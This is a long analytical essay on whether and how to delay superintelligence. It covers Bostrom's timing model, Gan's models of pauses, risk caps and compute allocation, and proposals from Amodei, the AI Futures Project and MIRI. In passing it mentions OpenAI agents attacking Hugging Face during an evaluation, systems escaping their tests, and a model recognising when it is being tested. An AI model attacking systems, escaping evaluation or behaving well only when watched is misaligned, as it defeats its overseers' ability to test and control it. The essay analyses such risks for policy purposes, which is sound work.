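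If a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million preventable deaths, at 170,000 a day. The true number would be lower, because new treatments have to go through trials and reach people around the world. It could still be enormous, and anyone proposing a long delay should take it into account.

But Bostrom's basic model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, whereas the model has 2.5 percent dying. Its rate is higher because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, while most deaths come late in life. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 7 percent instead of 19 percent. The death rate among people now alive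 would rise as they aged, so the correction would be smaller for a delay of decades.

Someone who cares only about people now alive may also have reason to wait. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a relative fall of 47 percent. If the risk kept falling at that rate each year, and every catastrophe killed everyone, Bostrom's basic formula would give a wait of nearly five years. The formula supports an immediate launch mainly when the initial risk is low or safety research makes little difference. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much safety research reduces the risk.

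### What about people who do not exist yet?

The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out everyone who might live in the future. One commenter under the forum version compared its stance to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others they kill to avoid it. The commenter added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

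Another commenter objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. In the surgery analogy, Bostrom would be letting a planner choose the operation date without asking the patient. The commenter also expected people to quote the paper as support for speeding up, despite its disclaimers.

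Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine a complicated moral question one part at a time. Concern for one's children favours a later launch, and concern for one's parents an earlier one. He agreed that existential risk needed a separate analysis, which he had left for possible future work. He also thought it plausible that people would misuse the paper, and said that the patient could still make the final decision after someone had analysed the trade-offs.

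A third commenter defended the stance by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. That may be true, but it does not show that a government should ignore future generations when deciding whether to risk human extinction.

The objection changes the answer a lot. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so someone who cares mostly about the long-term future should compare the launch risk with the background risk of extinction. If that background risk is 0.2 percent a year and safety research reduces the launch risk by 10 percent a year, they should launch when the launch risk has fallen to just under 2 percent, rather than 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, this means waiting about 31 years instead of 9. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper reached a similar conclusion, that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they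 lower existential risk.

The stance also makes two different kinds of disaster look equivalent. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 50 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of half the population. But if half the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Anyone who gives even a little weight to future people should therefore be more cautious than Bostrom's tables suggest.

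### How a pause can go wrong

A long delay also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes, which future people have an interest in avoiding. Existing AI could help people make biological weapons or run swarms of drones, and a more advanced system might have provided a defence. In one of Bostrom's variants, the death rate doubles once AI is nearly capable enough to launch, which shortens the best pauses. A medical breakthrough that reduced the death rate without superintelligence would make the best pauses much longer.

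Bostrom's models assume that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date, but he warns that real attempts to change it could do more harm than good. Pausing too early might seem pointless, and people would be less willing to accept another pause when they needed it. Work could move to secret projects or to countries that care less about safety. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. In each case the world would wait longer without learning as much, and the AI systems that people did build might be more dangerous.

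Stricter enforcement would prevent some of this, but a government strong enough to stop all frontier development might become more authoritarian in other ways. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. He points out that it could happen even if everyone involved were consistent, because each new generation of leaders may be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades and so postpone the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

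How serious these problems are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But the company's lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would cause more of these problems, and a global ban would be the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list shows only that a pause could do harm. A better-designed pause could avoid some of the problems.

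A long pause may also leave researchers with less to study. Weaker models let people learn how AI fails and adapt to living with it before the stakes rise. If development stops, researchers can keep studying existing models, but they will probably make the easiest discoveries first. In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that work on a finished system eventually reduces the risk by only 2 percent a year. A year of waiting would then lower a 20 percent risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the background risk of extinction is 0.2 percent a year, but not if it is 2 percent.

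## Should the delay come early or late, and who gives up the compute?

A government that can obtain a year's delay has to decide when to use it. Companies could stop before they build anything very dangerous, or build a powerful system and then hold it back from release. The year also has to produce safety knowledge, which requires compute that would otherwise go to customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows development, so deciding who gives up compute is partly a decision about delay.

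### The case for a late pause

Bostrom advises developers to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until the system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker models and guess which methods will work on the real one. Once it exists, they can run it in a confined setting, look for the ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, before the easier problems run out and progress falls back to roughly its old rate.

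In his model of these stages, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can also change when the system arrives, it is often best to make it arrive sooner. In one case, where the system would normally arrive in five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

Part of this hurry comes from counting only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations may still agree that the most useful time to wait is just before deployment. Bostrom also gives a practical reason for pausing late. Technical difficulty and competition largely determine when the system arrives, but a few company leaders or officials might be able to hold back a finished one.

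The weak point in the case for a late pause is Bostrom's assumption that a finished system cannot cause an AI catastrophe while its developers are still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a far more capable system might escape from its tests. A late pause would then mean running the most dangerous model in existence for months.

### The case for an early pause

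The AI Futures Project would start the delay much sooner. Its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 implies slowing down long before anyone has a superintelligent system to study.

In Gan's scenario, which uses the project's judgments, the argument for stopping at once is that an early pause adds little risk and its lessons protect every later model. The 12-month pause discussed earlier left a 40 percent chance of catastrophe with safety research at its usual rate. If companies also moved their capability-research compute into safety research, they would learn 2.16 times as fast, and the chance would fall to 15 percent.

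Waiting becomes less valuable as development goes on, because the current model is more dangerous and less development remains that could be made safer with new knowledge. If safety research continues at its usual rate, a short pause stops reducing the risk after month 15.9 of 18. That point moves to month 16.7 if safety research takes over the compute from capability research, and to month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

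A late pause also cannot undo the risk that companies have already taken. In the scenario, the hazard before month 15 adds up to a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. Even if a pause in month 15 removed all later risk, that 29 percent would remain, almost twice the risk that remains with the early pause. Bostrom's model doesn't have this problem, because all of its AI risk comes at launch.

Gan also tests two conditions that favour waiting. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, as Bostrom expects, and lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety research.

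| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best time to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

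A later pause is noticeably better only when both conditions hold, and even then it gains 3 percentage points. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the gain would be about 6 points. The case for a late pause would also be stronger if productivity more than tripled, and Bostrom's windfall may well be larger than a tripling.

Pausing too late seems to be a worse mistake than pausing too early. If a government stops development at once when month 9.2 would have been better, it gives up those 3 points. If it waits until month 9.2 in the main scenario, where stopping at once is better, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's formula is about 24 percent instead of 15. Late pauses also depend more on safety research succeeding. When research achieves nothing and compute keeps growing, a 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that begins in month 15 raises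 it by 7.7 points.

### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a government that wants to promise, before it knows how productive safety research is, that the monthly danger will never exceed a cap and that no advance will come more than 12 months late. Twelve months is about how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The 12-month limit applies to every advance, not just the last, because a rival could overtake the leader at any stage.

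The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three frontier companies. That is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's illustrative limit of 1 percent.

Gan starts with the last model of the takeoff period, which is the most dangerous. Without any safety knowledge, simply having that model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. (Five halvings would divide it by 32, and six would divide it by 64.)

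Even if a company gave all its compute to safety research, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast as usual, because extra compute has diminishing returns. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months.

It has 30 months available, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less productive, the 17.2 months would lengthen in proportion. They would reach 30 months at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed productivity. Writing a for productivity as a fraction of the assumed value, the requirement is

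a ≥ ln(57)/(0.236 × 30) ≈ 0.57,

where ln(57) is the amount of safety knowledge required and 0.236 is the most that a company can add in a month.

Below 0.57, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule. Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order would not help, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning for the whole 30 months. The government would have to allow more danger or more delay, unless someone found a better way to do safety research. The true minimum is somewhat higher than 0.57, because a company that spent all its compute on safety research for 30 months would never develop the last model.

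### Learning first, then repeating normal development

To keep both promises, Gan plans for the company to spend 12 months giving all its compute to safety research and making no progress on capability. The company then develops at full speed, making the same advances it would have made without the delay, each exactly a year later.

Because compute grows, repeating the original capability research later takes a smaller share of a company's chips. Suppose a company starts with 100 chips and would normally use 50 for capability research. Its compute doubles every six months, so a year later it has 400 chips. Repeating the original research still takes 50 at first, which is now an eighth of its chips instead of half. The company's total compute keeps growing at the same rate as the original research compute would have, so an eighth is enough until the end. The other seven eighths can go to safety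 research.

After an ordinary pause, companies could use the chips that had piled up to recover most of the lost time. In this case they would use those chips for safety research instead, but only if the regulator can hold capability research to an eighth of compute. A company that went back to using its usual half for capability research would start to recover the lost time and would have less compute for safety.

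The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step risk, the danger involved in building a new model. The 0.57 figure counts only the danger of having the last model in use. In Gan's scenario, including the danger of building that model doubles the hazard, so researchers have to halve it one more time. If productivity falls between the two figures, nobody knows whether a better plan could keep both promises.

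At 0.69 of the assumed productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the full assumed productivity it leaves 2 percent.

A cap would achieve much less if companies waited until they reached it. Suppose they developed at full speed until month 13, when the hazard reaches the cap, and then slowed down just enough to stay within it, moving the freed compute into safety research. At the assumed productivity, this also takes 12 months of delay, but it leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A monthly cap only weakly limits the cumulative hazard, because a company can spend many months close to the cap. Thirty months at the cap of 0.0492 would bring a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that adopts a cap should therefore also require early safety research, or limit the cumulative hazard directly.

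The delay would also be hard to predict. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, companies that slowed down only at the cap would have to delay by 25 to 33 months, depending on whether Gan adjusts the other danger figures to match. A rule that fixes how companies divide their compute makes the delay predictable, but the risk becomes uncertain instead, because it depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

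### What customers would lose

Under the plan that works from 0.69, customers receive nothing until month 30. Gan values this loss at 13 percent of the services they would have had over five years. The loss is small because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end.

If the government were confident that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, it could choose a gentler plan. The company would spend only 7.5 months on safety research alone, then divide its compute between capability research (21 percent), safety research (40 percent) and customers (39 percent). The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but still about half over two years. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore help customers as well as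 the regulator.

These estimates are probably too low. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does, but a company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to fund that growth without help from investors or a government. If growth slowed, capability research would need more than an eighth of compute for the repeat, leaving less for safety. In a simpler version with only state risk, Gan finds that this plan needs productivity 3.3 percent above the theoretical minimum with six-month doubling and about 17 percent above it with no growth.

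### When the guarantee fails

Learning first works well only if early lessons still apply to later models. If half of the knowledge stopped applying by the end of the takeoff period, the plan would need 1.07 times the assumed productivity instead of 0.69. A government that relied on Gan's central assumption about productivity would then promise more than it could deliver. As the experiments with automated researchers showed, there is little evidence on whether safety findings carry over to much stronger models.

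If safety research instead became three times as productive during takeoff, the plan would work from 0.64, but the theoretical minimum would fall to 0.22. That would leave much more room for a better plan, probably one that did more of its research later. A 36-month takeoff period makes the promises easier to keep, since learning first works from 0.59. However, it also raises the customers' loss to 43 percent of five-year services.

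A cap can also force a pause to start later than would otherwise be best. Gan considers a looser cap of 0.15 a month when safety research triples in productivity and half of early knowledge is lost. The company can then keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, researchers learn too slowly and retain too little to protect the last models. If it starts later, the company has already broken the cap. Without a cap, the best start would be month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe would be almost 5 percentage points lower.

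Gan gets the same figures of 0.57 and 0.69 when full-speed development carries a 25, 10 or 5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The cap falls along with the danger, to 0.0102 a month in the 25 percent case, so the matching figures are less reassuring than they seem. The result would be different if the government kept to one acceptable level of danger.

All of this also requires measuring the monthly hazard, and nobody knows how to do that. A regulator can count chips and inspect how companies use them, so a rule that specified a learning period and a division of compute would be easier to enforce than the cap. But the regulator would still need to estimate safety productivity to know how long the learning period should be.

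### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks who should give up compute for extra safety research. In the scenario, half of a company's compute normally goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

Moving compute from customers to safety research gives customers less service during the takeoff period but doesn't delay any advances. Moving it from capability research instead leaves customers with the same share for now, but they have to wait longer for better models. Each percentage point moved from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. This gives safety knowledge more time to grow, so the move removes about 25 percent more hazard than taking the same compute from customers.

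Whether the extra protection is worth the delay depends on whether customers can use the compute that becomes free when the takeoff period ends. The company then no longer needs its capability research, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so even a few days' delay postpones a large benefit, and taking compute from customers during takeoff does less harm. If the freed chips and data centres are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less from a delay, so capability research should give up compute too.

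In Gan's analysis, taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would have more than 63.5 percent of compute once development is finished. Below that share, the reverse is true. The evidence on which side of this threshold companies fall is mixed. In a filing Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but it also warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

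The dividing line shifts in favour of taking compute from capability research if cutting that research causes less delay, if much safety learning happens without dedicated compute, or if customers feel each further loss more sharply. It also depends on how much customers are expected to give up in total. At about three times the sacrifice in Gan's main case, the line rises above 100 percent, so it is always better to take the compute from capability research.

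Real companies may already differ enough from the scenario to change the answer. If capability research normally uses more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the better source, even if customers can use every freed chip. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But some of that must go to safety research and other internal work, and Gan's highest figure for the customers' share, 38 percent, would leave only 62 percent for everything else.

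### How much safety can customers pay for?

Gan's main calculation limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8 percent of compute reaches that limit and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers, because early findings protect more of the development that follows and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still weak. If the chance of catastrophe under full-speed development is 25 percent instead, doing more of the research early lowers it to 14 percent.

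Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the 75 percent case by less than one percentage point. The gain is so small because customers are allowed to lose only two months of service, and they would lose several times that much from a year's delay. It therefore doesn't show that delay adds almost nothing to a good research programme. Someone who expected a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would probably accept a larger loss of service.

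Without that limit on customers' losses, a regulator could use the full 12 months of delay, and Gan's other paper shows what it could gain by doing so. The next table compares five ways to use the delay. The last column covers ten sets of assumptions about safety research, including low productivity, knowledge that stops applying, and danger that continues after takeoff. Full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in every case.

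| How companies use 12 months of delay | Chance of catastrophe in the main scenario | Range across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 16% | 4–60% |
| Pause, with capability research's compute going to safety | 20% | 7–54% |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 58–69% |
| Slowing down only on reaching a monthly cap | 64.5% | 1–99.5% |
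| Letting only older models do AI research | 68% | 39–87% |

The minimum shares work well because they slow development from the start and raise safety research to 25 percent of compute. Customers get about 67 percent of compute, up from their usual 45, so the main drawback for them is that better models arrive later. The pause that gives all compute to customers delays development just as long but achieves much less, because safety learning falls to half its usual speed.

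The two rules at the bottom of the table slow AI development mostly late in the takeoff period. They work well if safety research becomes much more productive as compute grows. In that case, the chance of catastrophe under a monthly cap is only about 1 percent. But if safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, companies that slow down only when they reach the cap spend extra months with very dangerous models and learn little from them. The chance of catastrophe under the cap then rises to more than 99 percent, whereas minimum compute shares would still lower it to 60 percent.

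## How much extra time would be enough?

In Gan's calculations, the delay can last 12 months because a rival would need about that long to catch up. Safety research may need much more or much less time, depending partly on how much risk people will accept when the delay ends.

The table applies Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff period to three levels of acceptable risk. Safety research continues at its usual speed during the pause, and compute doesn't grow.

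| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Productivity of safety research | Pause needed for a 10% chance | Pause needed for a 5% chance | Pause needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | As fitted by Gan | 33 months | 47 months | Out of reach |
| 75% | Half as productive | 76 months | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 25% | As fitted by Gan | 12 months | 21 months | 48 months |
| 25% | Half as productive | 25 months | 45 months | Out of reach |

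Some levels of risk are out of reach because the model already in use adds a little hazard each month until researchers make it safer, and later research cannot undo that hazard. At the fitted productivity, a two-year pause lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 4 percent. Both reductions are large, but neither makes the risk very small. Two people could therefore agree about how fast safety research works and still ask for delays that differ by years. The figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on the assumption that researchers keep learning at the same rate for years, which is probably optimistic.

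People also disagree about what is in short supply. Carlsmith names three factors that help keep AI development safe: safety progress (the ability to build more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be), and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when it is too dangerous). More of one can make up for less of another. For example, a company that could measure the danger precisely would need to stop only when the danger was real, instead of having to slow down as a precaution.

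### Amodei's year or two

In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how to use AI. He knows that delay also does harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

According to NDTV Profit, he wants companies to use the time for alignment research, interpretability research and better tests, because powerful models may evade the current ones. He also wants them to work on "operational excellence", which means fixing weaknesses in how they monitor models, isolate them during tests, and manage training data and environments.

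Much of the operational work is ordinary engineering, which may help explain why a year or two seems enough to him. Anthropic has already started on it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, planned to move more than 100 others, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These repairs should make it harder for thieves to steal a model or for a model to escape, but they don't show whether a model has the aims its makers intended.

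In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". He says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if they can't. If the hard part of alignment is still unsolved, companies could spend the whole delay on careful engineering without solving it.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering frontier companies:

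- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would observe the waiting period before using much more capable models for AI research.
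- Regulators would hold back models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values.

In Carlsmith's terms, Amodei thinks companies can make enough safety progress if they have a little more time and use it well. The law he proposes would provide the capability restraint that companies find hard to exercise on their own while competing. Most of its provisions depend on risk evaluation.

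### A decade of slow development

Lifland replied the next day that people are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project expects an international agreement will probably be necessary.

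The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes such an agreement, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. They ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance, but let companies in several countries advance slowly towards superintelligence. Axios reports that the companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights (the learned parameters), so that outsiders could check their safety work.

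The project wants the extra ten years for alignment, but also to give governments time to make policy and to let more companies and countries share the power that AI brings. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work. Faster alignment research would not settle how a government should support a population that mostly earns no wages. So the research route can replace only part of the delay proposed in Plan A.

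Lifland would begin by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The project therefore sees all three of Carlsmith's factors as scarce: safety progress takes years, nobody can evaluate the risks reliably, and no country can sustain restraint for long enough on its own.

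### A halt of no fixed length

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, asks for a halt without saying how many years it should last. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until people could develop it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could still use existing AI. Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how they are used.

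A long halt would need both restrictions, because more efficient training would let companies achieve more and more within a fixed limit on computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that made training more efficient. Stopping the research is harder to verify than enforcing the limit, because a few people can work on an idea without a data centre.

The institute acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. It still supports the treaty because it thinks racing towards superintelligence is even more dangerous.

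Leaving the length of the delay open makes sense if Soares is right that alignment depends on theory that nobody can hurry. An extra year or two would then help only if researchers had nearly finished, and they might not know how close they were until late in the process. The institute therefore expects much less safety progress than Amodei does and relies almost entirely on restraint.

Lifland considers both this treaty and Plan A worth negotiating. Amodei objects to any pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. A treaty that China also kept would address only the first objection. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the main disagreement is about diplomacy and verification; otherwise, it is about how hard alignment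 is and how much would be lost by waiting.

### Is slowing down worth the cost?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends preparing for a slowdown without yet deciding to have one. Preparation can be worthwhile even if a slowdown will probably be unnecessary. If the tools for checking compliance take two years to build and takeoff lasts 18 months, a government that starts building them when takeoff begins will finish too late.

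Opinions about the need for a slowdown can also change quickly. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about the attack on Hugging Face. Preparing first makes most sense if the main shortage is risk evaluation, because better evidence could then change the decision. But preparation has risks too, because governments that gain the power to restrict AI may use it for other purposes.

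Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more fundamental argument against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with new methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products developing on different timescales. They also think people and organisations can stay in control without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. If they are right, society already has most of the time that the others want to gain.

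They also warn that policies designed to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A rule that restricted AI to a few licensed companies could well increase that inequality. They would rather have governments reduce their uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient. In Carlsmith's terms, they want better risk evaluation but see little need for restraint.

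Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a company can run a dangerous model long before most businesses would use it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on how quickly customers were adopting OpenAI's agents.

Other opponents worry more about competition and lost benefits. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026) discussed a reply to Amodei from the investor David Sacks, including whether product liability could replace regulation and how many cancer cures would be lost to an eighteen-month pause.

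Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough by itself. He has a good case, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The lost cures are a more serious objection. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep finding new uses for existing models, which could still transform medicine. A pause would therefore delay only what stronger models would have added, but that could be a lot if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

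### Ending a delay on a fixed date

A fixed end date for a delay is easy to check without measuring safety, and companies can plan for it. But someone has to choose the date before knowing how long the research will take. Suppose the research needs between 0 and 10 extra years, with every length equally likely. A two-year delay would end too early four times out of five. A ten-year delay would always be long enough, but on average five of those years would be unnecessary.

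A fixed date also gives companies little reason to hurry their safety research, since they can restart on that day no matter what they have learned. They may put more effort into preparing to train the largest possible model when the restriction ends.

Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the Plan A scenario, but the plan could require a longer delay. Lifland says the project's goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If alignment took until 2045, meeting that goal would mean waiting until then.

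### Ending a delay when AI meets a safety standard

A standard avoids having to guess how long research will take and rewards companies for making safety progress sooner. NDTV Profit describes a version that Amodei suggested in September. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to pass a checkpoint by showing evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

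It is hard to know whether a model meets the standard. Even capability is hard to measure, and Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Safety is harder still to measure, because the failures that matter most should be very rare. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and for one in a million they need about 3 million. They also have to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, which is doubtful when a model like Astra can recognise about half of them.

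Companies can also try more than once. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck and a company submits ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent. Mowshowitz thinks companies could also manipulate their risk reports by following the wording of the law without taking its purpose seriously.

It also matters who decides whether a model has passed. Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic considers its own security and alignment work good enough, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that no outsider can audit the original schedule or the delay. The evaluators now working inside the company might eventually be able to audit them if the company gives them enough access. But outsiders who can see the evidence may still have no power to enforce the standard. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say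 it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

A strict standard might also never be met. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades. Until then, a regulator who demanded proof that the risk was below 1 percent might have to refuse every model, including safe ones, because the evidence would be too weak to tell a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk. Karnofsky preferred to let companies adopt rough standards early and keep revising them. However, a rough standard may let a dangerous model through.

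Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but he expects disputes over their decisions because the science of risk assessment is so poor. For now, the AI Futures Project opposes setting the pace by safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thinks companies might get round limits on compute more easily than tests of how models behave. But inspectors can count chips, and they can't yet tell when a model is behaving well only for the test. So a cap looks easier to enforce for now, though it doesn't determine when development should speed up again.

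Governments could combine a date with a standard. Amodei's waiting period does roughly this. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, but an agency could extend it substantially. The fixed period gives researchers some time even if the tests are poor, and the extension gives them more if progress is slow. The law would still need a default for cases where the evidence was unclear, as it was with Astra. If waiting had been the legal default, OpenAI could not have released Astra when it did.

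## Can one company or country slow down without being overtaken?

OpenAI could have chosen to hold Astra back, but its rivals would not have had to wait. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Waiting may not prevent the danger either, because a rival can build the same kind of system.

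Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each competitor has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety takes time, so it lowers a competitor's score, which is c − s. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

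Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.5. The company with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins, and the loser gets nothing. If both choose full safety, a level of 1, A wins with −0.2 to B's −0.5. But B can overtake A by lowering its safety to 0.6, and A can retake the lead by lowering its own to 0.8. They keep undercutting each other until B has no safety left to give up. A then wins with a safety level just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster is slightly more than 70 percent, even though A would also have won if both had kept full safety. A's lead in capability limits how much safety it can keep, so if the two companies were equally capable, both would end up with none.

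### Three companies racing

In Gan's version, companies compete by moving faster rather than by cutting safety. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, each company ends up with a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's final value.

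Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning. If company n finishes in month Tₙ, its chance is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (the sum of e^(−κT) for all three companies),

where κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a company that finishes a year before two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of a third.

Suppose the companies are racing at full speed and one considers finishing a month later. The delay would lower the value of its future business by 0.25 percent because money that arrives later is worth less, and by another 2.5 percent because it would be less likely to win. The delay would also make its own models somewhat safer, lowering the industry's cumulative hazard by about 0.0275. The cost and the benefit are both about 2.75 percent, so the company has no reason to slow down.

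If all three finished a month later, nobody's odds would change, so each company would lose only 0.25 percent. The cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083, because all three would have safer models. The benefit would be 33 times the cost. In general, racing companies accept another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would remove at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

of cumulative hazard, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule, they accept it if the month removes at least r. The table shows how much this changes the result.

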